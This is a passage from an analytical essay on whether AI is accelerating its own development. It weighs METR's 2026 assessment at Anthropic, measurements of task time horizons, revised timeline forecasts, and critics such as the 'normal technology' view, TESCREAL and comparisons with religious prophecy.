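Larger samples would not solve these problems by themselves. Anthropic (2026) polled nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025, but about their hopes and fears. It found, for example, that 64% feared AI would take people's jobs, which is not evidence of how fast AI might improve itself. AI Impacts repeated its survey of researchers in 2024, and Grace promised the results soon in a *FAQ* on its methods. Nobody seems to have published newer answers to the three explosion questions from a large group of researchers, so the 53% that people still quote dates from October 2023, before AI systems did much of the work at the companies that build them.

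## How measurements of AI-assisted research are changing minds

Gentic.news reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared software. This does not make research five times as fast, because someone still has to choose the question, wait for the experiments and work out what the results mean. Companies and outside evaluators have therefore also tried other measurements.

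| What they measure | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the work AI does | How much staff rely on AI | How much faster the whole project goes |
| Length of task AI completes | How much AI can do without help | Work that nobody can check automatically |
| Pace at which models improve | Whether progress has sped up | What caused the change |
| Quality of whole research projects | Whether AI could replace a researcher | Most subjects, because expert judging is slow |

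### From more code to more research

In July 2026 METR calculated what an eightfold rise in code output would mean for research at Anthropic. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and code and other work matter equally, total output rises by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8. Other standard economic models also gave more than a doubling. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, so the gain would be smaller if the new code were wordier.

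People's own estimates are lower. In a survey METR published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Some of the extra work was presumably not worth doing without AI. METR doubts that people judge such gains well. When it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, METR concluded that a survey of the company's staff was weak evidence because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. Anthropic's summary had also counted a missing answer as negative.

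In February METR said its latest estimate of how much time AI saves developers was probably too low. Its controlled trial decides at random whether a developer may use AI on a given task, which should make the results more reliable. But developers who expect AI to save them a lot of time have become less willing to risk working without it, and they hold back the tasks where it would help most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who took part.

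OpenAI publishes similar figures about its own staff. In September it announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments, but warns that overall progress will probably not speed up as much.

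### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Another approach is to measure how fast the models improve rather than what researchers do. METR did this at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed around fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

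The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the estimates:

| Basis | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
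| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. The earlier figures for Anthropic's models may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

Outsiders would have had trouble finding this acceleration. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz says the public models alone could fit a single jump, at Anthropic's Mythos model, with progress otherwise at the old rate. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the unreleased models rule out that explanation.

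METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current speed-up. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But AI could not make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, where researchers told METR they saw only "signs of life".

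Readers cannot check most of this. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, and said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR took no payment and disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. The AECI scores give some public support to the estimate of a twofold speed-up, but the claim that AI caused most of it depends almost entirely on METR's judgement.

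Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much. The company must decide whether progress has reached or will reach that speed, and whether AI is plausibly the reason. In its public August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the private version expressed less certainty. METR calculated from the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, though Anthropic thought its own central estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but calls it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

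On 10 November Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this decision on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed. The measurement could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, too wide a range to show whether the company was above or below the threshold of 2, so the decision had to depend on how cautious Anthropic chose to be.

### How long a task AI can complete

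Later in November METR updated its measurements of *time horizons*. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long skilled people need for the task. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The longest horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimate that horizons double every 3.6 months, or grow tenfold a year. At that rate the longest horizon would be nearly seven working weeks by late 2027.

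Doubling times that kept shrinking would suggest that AI is speeding up its own development, but a constant doubling time would not, however short. Anthropic's figures show a fall from seven months to four, but companies were also spending much more on computing power in those years.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more robust than the individual estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also change if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, a possible bias that remains untested.

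The same proportional increase in task length can also add different amounts of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how difficulty for AI varies with the time a task takes people. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

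The largest gap in these measurements is work without a checkable answer. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI had already found that faster progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can train a model by automatically rewarding correct answers. Developers can't reward a model this way for choosing a good research direction, at least not for months.

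The companies' own figures are lower too. In November OpenAI published data on how its coding agents performed in actual research. The agents finished 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. If success falls as tasks get longer, these agents would succeed half the time on tasks that take a person somewhat under four hours, compared with up to 27 hours for METR's tasks.

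This difference gave Ramez Naam numbers to support the case he had made in September against an imminent intelligence explosion. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) converts each model's score on the Epoch index into the time horizon METR would be expected to find, and compares it with the horizon the companies report. At 80% success, the converted horizon is 33 times the reported one at OpenAI and 41 times at Google. For the best models of September, the index gives 26.7 hours. Naam's ratios put the companies' own figures at about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google. He adds that OpenAI's horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the popular charts predict.

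Naam is right that a benchmark score is a poor guide to what AI can do in an office. But his ratios probably exaggerate the gap because, as he discusses himself, some real tasks are impossible. If a fifth of the requests in a company's records were impossible, even a perfect worker could complete only 80% of them. The gap is much smaller at 50% success, where OpenAI's agents manage tasks of a few hours.

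He also considers the objection that Anthropic may be far ahead. He has little data from Anthropic because it has not released figures as detailed as OpenAI's, and he calls its redactions irresponsible. METR's twofold estimate and Naam's short horizons are therefore based on data from different companies, and both could be correct.

### Whole research projects

Most tests of AI research ask a system to repeat something people have already done. PaperBench, for example, has an agent reproduce a published machine-learning paper and grades the attempt against a list of criteria drawn up with the paper's authors. Repeating known work makes grading possible but removes much of the uncertainty of research. Peer review is an alternative, but AI can generate papers so cheaply that a developer could submit hundreds and advertise only the few that reviewers liked.

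*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), by a team that includes the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, tests agents in a way that is closer to how a lab would use them. In its "shadow evaluations", an agent works on the same question as an unpublished paper without seeing the paper, and the researchers who wrote the paper then judge the agent's attempt. Forecasts of recursive self-improvement often assume that researchers will hand whole projects to agents and use the results, and this method tests that assumption directly. Other researchers can repeat it with new papers and stronger models.

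Its main weakness is its small scale, since the first study covered only two papers. The judges might also undervalue a good answer that differs from their own solution, which they spent months on. *Into the Unknown*, a benchmark from October 2026, partly addresses this problem by splitting each author's criteria into small, separate questions. Graders are then less likely to be swayed by a paper that reads well but reports experiments nobody ran as described.

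In February 2026, Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho tested AI on tasks from his own job. It failed all of them, and he forecast that this would change by the end of the decade. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a later test of models on Epoch's work, from graphic design to planning research projects, graded by the standard Epoch applies to employees. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%.

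A second round three weeks later included newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra again scored 65%, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 82%, although the two are roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmarks. The models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble identifying the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a problem for a system meant to decide which of its own changes are improvements.

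The 17-point difference between two models with the same benchmark score supports Naam's complaint about benchmarks and lends some support to the objection that Anthropic is ahead at real work. The best score also rose by 17 points between the two rounds, so even if the standard isn't met in November 2026, it may be met soon after.

### Who changed their forecasts

METR's staff had not expected to find a large acceleration, according to Mowshowitz. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz was surprised mainly that others were surprised, since the companies had been saying much the same for months.

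The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November made the largest revision. All its contributors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow its development a great deal. Previously, even the contributor with the shortest forecast gave this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. They now see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Their main evidence is the estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one lab.

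Another forecasting group, Sentinel, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, Nextgov/FCW reported in *"I was seriously wrong"*. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also shortened his forecast, largely because AI had advanced so quickly in mathematics. Earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he wrote that he now expects AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

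These revisions are less independent than they look. The AI Futures Project relies heavily on one estimate about one company, so anyone who revises a forecast because the project did is counting that estimate twice. Patel's reason is separate, but it rests on progress in mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. His forecast assumes that this progress will carry over to research judgement, where METR and Epoch found models weak.

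Others changed their views less. Ege Erdil's study of chess programs gave the only central estimate below 1 for *r*, the returns to research effort. In a debate that Patel published in late November, Erdil said his median date for full automation was 2040. He still saw about a 20% chance that an explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kapoor, who regards AI as a "normal technology", was not surprised that models do worse on open-ended tasks. The dispute is partly about how to weigh the evidence. People who changed their minds gave most weight to how fast scores are rising, while Naam gives more weight to how often AI finishes real work.

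### Why one speed-up does not prove a self-sustaining loop

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, explains how much a doubling implies. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons as follows:

1. Models improve through better algorithms and larger training runs. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve by more than twice the old rate for overall progress to double. She allows for a factor of 2 to 3.
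2. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and AI adds only to the work, that work must increase by the square of the speed-up, or about four- to ninefold.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI's contribution must keep growing just to maintain the new pace. She guesses that it is now about tenfold.

Some Anthropic staff informally report a twelvefold gain. Cotra finds the match striking, but METR's own work shows how unreliable such reports are. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

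Her third step also shows why it might not compound. If *r* is below 1, a single large increase in research effort could still have doubled the pace for a while, and the first year would look much the same whether or not the speedup compounded.

The extra effort may not all have come from AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training, but researchers also need computing power for experiments. If AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had good reason to give them more chips to test their ideas. Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. Making progress 2.5 times as fast then takes 5.3 times as much labour if research compute stays the same, but only three times as much if it doubles. Tadepalli estimates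 that counting the likely growth in research compute brings AI's share of the acceleration below half.

Even if AI still deserves the credit because it gave Anthropic the reason to buy the chips, a loop that needs more chips on every round can't go faster than the chip supply allows. Davidson and his colleagues at Forethought worry most about a different kind of explosion, one that needs no extra chips.

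Tom Davidson draws a similar line between the two conclusions. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats the assessment as strong evidence that full automation of AI research will come soon, but only moderate evidence that an explosion will follow. He splits the loop into three links:

- **Better models provide more research labour.** This link is much stronger than he had thought.
- **More labour increases total research effort, even without more computing power.** A doubling of progress rules out the strictest version of the compute bottleneck, though a milder one could still appear later.
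- **More effort produces better models.** He finds this link slightly stronger than before, because new training methods brought more progress than expected.

His second inference assumes that only labour had accelerated. If Tadepalli is right about research compute, the doubling is much weaker evidence about that bottleneck. Anthropic could settle the point by publishing how much computing power its researchers used for experiments each month.

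Researchers could test the whole loop by measuring how long a company takes to make each of several equal gains in ability while its research and training compute stays fixed and it hires few people. If each gain took less time than the one before over several generations of models, AI would be adding research effort faster than the work was getting harder. If each gain took longer, the speed-up of 2026 would look like a one-time increase. The gains would have to include work like Epoch's, because a lab could otherwise pass the test by improving only on problems with checkable answers.

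Companies are unlikely to freeze their computing power for an experiment, but an analyst could subtract the effect of extra chips if a company reported them. METR could already have seen part of the answer at Anthropic, because the evidence the company removed included the estimates of algorithmic progress.

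## Critics who reject the singularity as a way of thinking about AI

Sceptics such as Thorstad and Naam mostly accept that it matters whether AI systems can rapidly improve AI systems, but other critics reject this framing. Some argue that AI will change society slowly however fast the technology improves. Others argue that belief in a singularity serves the people who promote it, or that it is a religious prophecy retold in technical language. The history of electricity is relevant to the first claim, because it shows how quickly societies adopt a technology, but the claim about whose interests the idea serves needs different evidence. Showing that the idea serves a company's interests or resembles a prophecy would not show that it is false.

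### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, published their essay *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025, two weeks after the AI Futures Project's scenario "AI 2027". By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity, and they expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) restate their central claim that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when a company develops it. Deployment takes many steps, so people have many chances to influence the outcome. Many limits on AI's power also lie outside the AI system, so a better design cannot remove them.

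They divide the path from invention to use into four stages. The examples below come from the slides for Narayanan's World Bank talk, *AI as Normal Technology*.

| Stage | Example | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Language models | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | A capable model may still be unreliable |
| Early adoption | Individuals build simple apps with AI | People need time to learn, and risky uses need safety checks |
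| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person | Organisations, laws and habits have to change |

The limit on methods is most relevant to an intelligence explosion. The essay cites a study of more than a billion citations in 241 subjects, which found that new ideas break through less easily in fields that publish more papers. AI researchers neglected neural networks for decades. If automated researchers picked up the same habits, a huge increase in their number might produce many more papers without many more new ideas.

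For products, the essay compares games with driving. The program AlphaZero mastered chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop: better driving allows more realistic tests, and those tests supply better data. But mistakes on the road are dangerous, so developers could extend the tests only gradually, and the loop took more than twenty years.

Adoption can be slow even when the technology is ready. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of machine learning to predict people's behaviour, such as estimating whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. Caution can be justified. One hospital tool for detecting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice.

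They expect adaptation to take longest. When electricity arrived, factory owners replaced their steam engines but changed little else, which did not work well. It took them about 40 years to learn to put power wherever they needed it and to rearrange the whole factory around the assembly line. That also required new ways of hiring and training workers.

### The objection to "superintelligence"

Narayanan and Kapoor consider superintelligence either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. They argue that nobody can rank different species or machines on a single scale of intelligence, a difficulty that Chalmers also met. They prefer to ask about power, the ability to change one's environment. Human power has grown enormously while human brains have stayed much the same. A visitor from the ancient past would find modern people superintelligent because of their better tools and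 greater knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another such tool, so as it improves, people who use it become more capable too. They therefore think the relevant comparison is between AI acting alone and people working with AI.

They say chess is a poor guide to that comparison because speed gives a computer a decisive advantage in chess, while in most other tasks people are limited by missing knowledge or by the nature of the task. No intelligence could forecast the exact weather a year ahead, for example, because tiny errors in the starting measurements grow too fast. They make the testable predictions that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

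The main published reply is the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It cites a 2017 parody that uses the same reasoning to argue that no machine can be larger than a person. Size has no single measure either, since height, weight and volume can rank things differently, yet a jumbo jet is plainly larger than a human. The parody rebuts the claim that superintelligence is meaningless, but it gives no reason to think that anyone can build a machine so much more intelligent than people that the choice of measure stops mattering.

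According to the reply, there is also no reason to place the limit on forecasting at today's human level. In 1980 the best forecasters seemed to be professional pundits. Superforecasters later beat them, and teams of superforecasters with simple software did better still. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that they never claimed the limit was fixed, and that better data and training, some of it from AI, can raise human performance too. But this answer assumes that people using AI will keep doing better than AI alone. If AI alone came to do as well, people would lose their advantage even if their own performance kept rising.

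### Replies on speed, and the changes of 2026

The AI Futures Project thinks the most aggressive users, rather than the most cautious, will set the pace of adoption. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without their hospital having decided on it. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey by the American Medical Association in which 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Both findings can be true if most doctors use AI occasionally or for lesser tasks.

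A more serious objection is that an intelligence explosion needs very few adopters. Companies that build AI are skilled at using it, face little regulation and can start using a new model at once. The three later stages would therefore hardly slow a feedback loop inside such a company, though they would slow its later attempts to turn better AI into medicines, factories or political power. The AI Futures Project expects a superintelligence to remove many of those obstacles itself, for instance by influencing officials to cut bureaucracy. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and institutions to keep control of those obstacles.

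Slow adoption also delays benefits more than it protects people from harm, because criminals can use AI without anyone's approval. In response, Narayanan and Kapoor propose resilience, which means strengthening society's ability to withstand and recover from many kinds of shock.

Other critics dislike the word "normal". *AI is not normal technology*, a post on LessWrong, argues that a technology can have gradual effects at first without being continuous with earlier technologies. *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?* cites an interview in which Narayanan describes AI systems that chief executives could hand most big decisions to, and asks how such a technology could count as normal. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they want people to treat AI as they treat other powerful technologies, and that they are not sorting technologies into normal and abnormal ones. They call their view "as much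 a prescription as a prediction".

The two camps agree on some points. According to a joint statement of November 2025, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, "AI 2027" predicts that progress will be continuous but will accelerate rapidly around the time AI automates AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that there will be no single moment when self-improvement begins is therefore not an objection to that forecast.

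The normal-technology position has since changed most on self-improvement. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI researchers were nowhere close to achieving it, and admitted in a footnote that their thesis was more likely to be wrong if someone did. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at ICML in July 2026, Narayanan (2026) called recursive self-improvement achievable in the lab. He defended the framework "unless and until" some discontinuity, such as self-improvement, makes AI's future effects very different from its past ones.

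His arguments now focus mainly on what self-improvement would lead to. He distinguishes it from humanlike AI, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence, and says none of the four implies any other. A company might announce self-improvement because its model had generated thousands of small changes and kept those that worked. He calls this "glorified hyperparameter search", meaning an automated search for better settings. At the other extreme, a system might replace the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people worldwide whose ideas improve AI. He expects the first kind to make models faster and cheaper, because a computer can check speed and cost. He doubts it would make them creative, because nobody knows how to test creativity well.

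Narayanan's evidence on creativity quickly became dated. He illustrated the gap with a remark by Dwarkesh Patel. By November, progress in mathematics had persuaded Patel to shorten his forecast. That progress fits Narayanan's distinction, since proofs can be checked, but it weakens his suggestion that AI is far from great intellectual discoveries. Kapoor's shadow evaluations test the harder kind of work directly by giving agents open-ended research questions.

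Narayanan also reports measurements of reliability, which differs from average accuracy. An agent with 70% accuracy might always succeed at the same 70% of tasks, so a business can safely give it those tasks. Or it might fail unpredictably at any task 30% of the time, which makes it far less useful. Across about two years of models from three companies, accuracy rose sharply while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. This helps explain why businesses adopt AI more slowly than test scores would suggest. It applies less to an AI company's own research, where staff can run an unreliable agent many times and keep the best result.

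Because of its condition about a discontinuity, the framework cannot be evidence that no explosion will occur. It describes how AI would change the world without an explosion, and it gives good reasons to expect delays afterwards if one did occur.

### The TESCREAL argument

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, founded the Distributed AI Research Institute after leaving Google in a dispute over a research paper. She and Torres, the philosopher who left effective altruism, published *The TESCREAL Bundle* in *First Monday* in April 2024. They ask why so many companies want to build artificial general intelligence when nobody has defined it precisely. They argue that engineers can test a system with a stated purpose but cannot test the safety of one that is supposed to do everything. They attribute the goal of building it to seven overlapping movements, whose initials spell TESCREAL.

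| Movement | Main idea |
|---|---|
| Transhumanism | Technology should take people beyond the limits of body and mind |
| Extropianism | A transhumanism of the 1990s that favoured endless growth and free markets |
| Singularitarianism | A singularity is coming, and people should help it go well |
| Cosmism | People should merge with machines and spread through the universe |
| Rationalism | People should reason better, as the community around LessWrong tries to do |
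| Effective altruism | People should find and fund the most effective ways of doing good |
| Longtermism | The interests of people who may live in the far future matter enormously |

Gebru and Torres trace this bundle to eugenics, the movement to improve the human population by controlling who has children. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. In 1996 Bostrom sent a racist email to the Extropians list, and he apologised for it when it resurfaced in 2023. In his 2002 paper on existential risks, he included the possibility that less intelligent people would have more children. Gebru and Torres argue that the habit of ranking people by intelligence survives in the ambition to build a superior mind.

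Gebru and Torres argue that pursuing artificial general intelligence does harm now. Companies pay workers in poor countries very little to label disturbing material, use artists' work without permission and release systems that reproduce racial and sexual stereotypes. In the critics' view, talk of "benefiting humanity" helps those companies avoid responsibility. They recommend building systems for defined tasks that engineers can test.

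These critics have strong evidence that the movements share people and money. Bostrom helped found an international transhumanist association, wrote on the Extropians list and inspired much of longtermism, and a few donors have funded several of the movements. The evidence about motive is weaker, because Huxley's beliefs are not evidence of what an AI researcher today wants. Many people also came to worry about an intelligence explosion independently of these movements. Good was a statistician whose argument did not depend on transhumanism, and Hinton and Bengio spent decades building neural networks before they warned about them.

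James Hughes, a sociologist and transhumanist, and Eli Sennesh criticized the TESCREAL label in 2023, in *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*. They argued that it treats loose links between people as a single project and ignores left-wing transhumanists. Ozy Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* (2024), objects that it lumps together people who disagree deeply. Yudkowsky, for example, wants to stop the development of superintelligence, while others in the supposed bundle want to speed it up. Torres answers that both sides believe such machines will decide humanity's future. They do, but this belief connects them much more loosely than a common ideology would, and many people outside all seven movements share it.

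An idea's history does not settle whether it is true. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson developed much of the mathematics of correlation while promoting eugenics, and that mathematics is still valid. But an idea's origins matter when outsiders have to rely on a group's judgement, for instance about which risks deserve funding or what values a machine should have. The TESCREAL argument is therefore more useful for deciding who should govern AI than for estimating *r*, the returns to research effort.

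### Whether the idea distracts from present harms

*Humanity in the Age of AI* calls the fear of superintelligence an ideological distraction. It argues that this fear leads policymakers to spend effort on a threat that does not exist, lets the largest companies present themselves as the only ones able to keep AI safe, and leads the public to accept present harms as necessary to prevent an apocalypse. The article gives no measurements of these effects.

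Policy offers some evidence that priorities differ. Tech Policy Press compares a 2022 White House document that treated discrimination as a safety problem with a 2024 California bill that focused on mass casualties and enormous financial damage. A model could satisfy either standard and fail the other. At a 2023 AI safety summit, Vice President Kamala Harris asked whether fake explicit images from an abusive partner were not "existential" for the woman depicted. The comparison shows that people who say "safety" may have different victims in mind, but not that attention to one group reduces attention to the other.

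Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the charge that talk of existential risk distracts people from AI's present harms in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025). In three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, those who read about existential risk became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained the greater concern. This is good evidence against the charge for public opinion, at least over a short period. The experiments did not measure effects on legislators' time or donors' money, which are limited. Whether existential risk draws money away from present harms depends on what that money would otherwise have paid for, and a donor who gives to prevent extinction might never have funded research on biased hiring software.

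### How rarely safety and ethics researchers work together

The quarrel also shows in who writes papers together. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, began with 102,329 papers from twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept papers that contained any of 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking", or 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias". In a trial on hand-labelled papers, this search wrongly accepted about half of the irrelevant ones, so they had a language model remove papers that were mainly about something else. This left 6,442 papers. On a sample of 120 decisions, one human checker agreed with the model 109 times and the other 113 times.

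A paper counted as safety if it used only safety terms, as ethics if it used only ethics terms, and as mixed if it used both. The same rule applied to each author's papers taken together.

| | Safety only | Ethics only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 44.6% | 45.9% | 9.5% |
| Authors with at least two papers | 27.0% | 22.0% | 51.0% |

Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of collaborations among authors with at least two papers were between people on the same side. Their figures imply that random pairing would have put only about half in that category. But the 83.1% matches their separate percentages for safety and ethics only if they counted every author as belonging to one side or the other, so they must have either assigned the mixed authors to a side or left them out. If they left them out, the 83.1% covers fewer than half of the authors with at least two papers and omits the people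 most likely to work with both sides.

A small number of well-connected authors account for most of the connections between AI safety and AI ethics research. The top 1%, about 46 people, lie on 58% of the shortest co-author chains between the two fields, and the top 5% lie on 88%. Roytburg and Miller conclude that the connection is fragile. However, when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figures were still 53% and 86%. A few prolific people connect almost everyone in the network, and links between the two fields depend on them only slightly more than other links do.

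Chains of up to five collaborations connect 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when the labels are assigned at random. They connect 23.6% of pairs of safety researchers but only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers. Ethics researchers are therefore loosely connected even to one another, which accounts for some of their distance from safety researchers.

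AI safety and AI ethics share subjects. Researchers in both fields try to explain what happens inside a model, which safety researchers call interpretability and ethics researchers discuss as transparency. They also study how people can supervise complex systems. Roytburg and Miller propose joint conference tracks and tests that measure both fairness and resistance to misuse.

The study measures a broader divide than the one over the singularity. Its safety terms include "jailbreaking" and "testing", so many of the safety authors may never have written about an intelligence explosion. Co-authorship also reflects training and shared methods, and two groups can work separately without rejecting each other's conclusions.

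### The comparison with religious prophecy

In his book *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made the most detailed comparison of popular books by Kurzweil, the roboticist Hans Moravec and others with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalyptic texts. He also did fieldwork at Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute and in the virtual world Second Life.

Geraci found the same pattern in ancient religious texts and in the writing of Moravec and Kurzweil. In the ancient texts, believers feel out of place in a corrupt world and expect God to replace it with a perfect one, where they will live in purified bodies. Moravec and Kurzweil describe the body as frail and the brain as limited, and they expect intelligent machines to transform the world and people to survive by moving their minds into computers. Geraci argues that such promises also bring robotics prestige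 and funding. He studied what the ideas do for the people who hold them and did not try to judge whether the predictions would come true.

The anthropologist Abou Farman reached a different view of similar people in *On Not Dying* (2020). He did fieldwork among Americans who hope to live indefinitely through technology, including those who arrange to have their bodies frozen after death. Farman argues that their hopes grow out of secular thought. They no longer believe in the soul or the afterlife, but they still want answers about death and purpose, and they look for them in science. On this account, people who call the singularity disguised Christianity overlook what is modern about it.

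Beth Singler, also an anthropologist, studied an episode from the LessWrong forum in *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* (2017). In 2010 a user suggested that a future superintelligence might punish people who had known it was possible but had not helped to build it. The idea distressed some readers, and Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned discussion of it for years. Singler compares it to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. The episode shows that people with no religious belief can reason their way to something like divine judgement, but it is too unusual to show how most members of the community think.

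The resemblance is also much stronger for some versions of the singularity than for others. Kurzweil promises longer life and a union with machines, but neither is part of Good's argument, and in the economists' growth equations the explosion may never start. Resemblance is also a poor guide to whether a prediction is true, because warnings about nuclear war describe the end of the world too, and nuclear weapons are real.

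Geraci's comparison does give a reason to watch how believers treat failed predictions, since a prophet can always choose a later date. Good, for example, moved his expected date later. A forecast differs from a prophecy if its author says beforehand what result would count against it. Measurements of AI progress on a fixed stock of chips could count against a forecast of an intelligence explosion.

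## How books, open letters and the press carry the debate

Even when a forecast specifies exactly what would count against it, the public may hear only the predicted date. Most people first hear of an intelligence explosion from a film, a headline or a podcast. In MIRI's reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky wrote that when he told drivers he worked on AI, half the time they answered "Oh, like Skynet!", a reference to the hostile machine in the *Terminator* films.

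Findings also change as specialists and critics pass them on. The AI Futures Project relied mainly on METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up when it forecast that AI might soon beat top experts at virtually everything. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that this goes a step beyond METR's report, which studied the automation of AI research. Beating experts in every field might also require data from outside AI research, and the report has no evidence about that. Salvaggio, a critic, writes that METR traced 80% of the speed-up to AI's help with code, though METR's guess covered AI's help of every kind. He also calls the report "commissioned by Anthropic", which may mislead readers into thinking the company paid for it.

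### Books and scenarios

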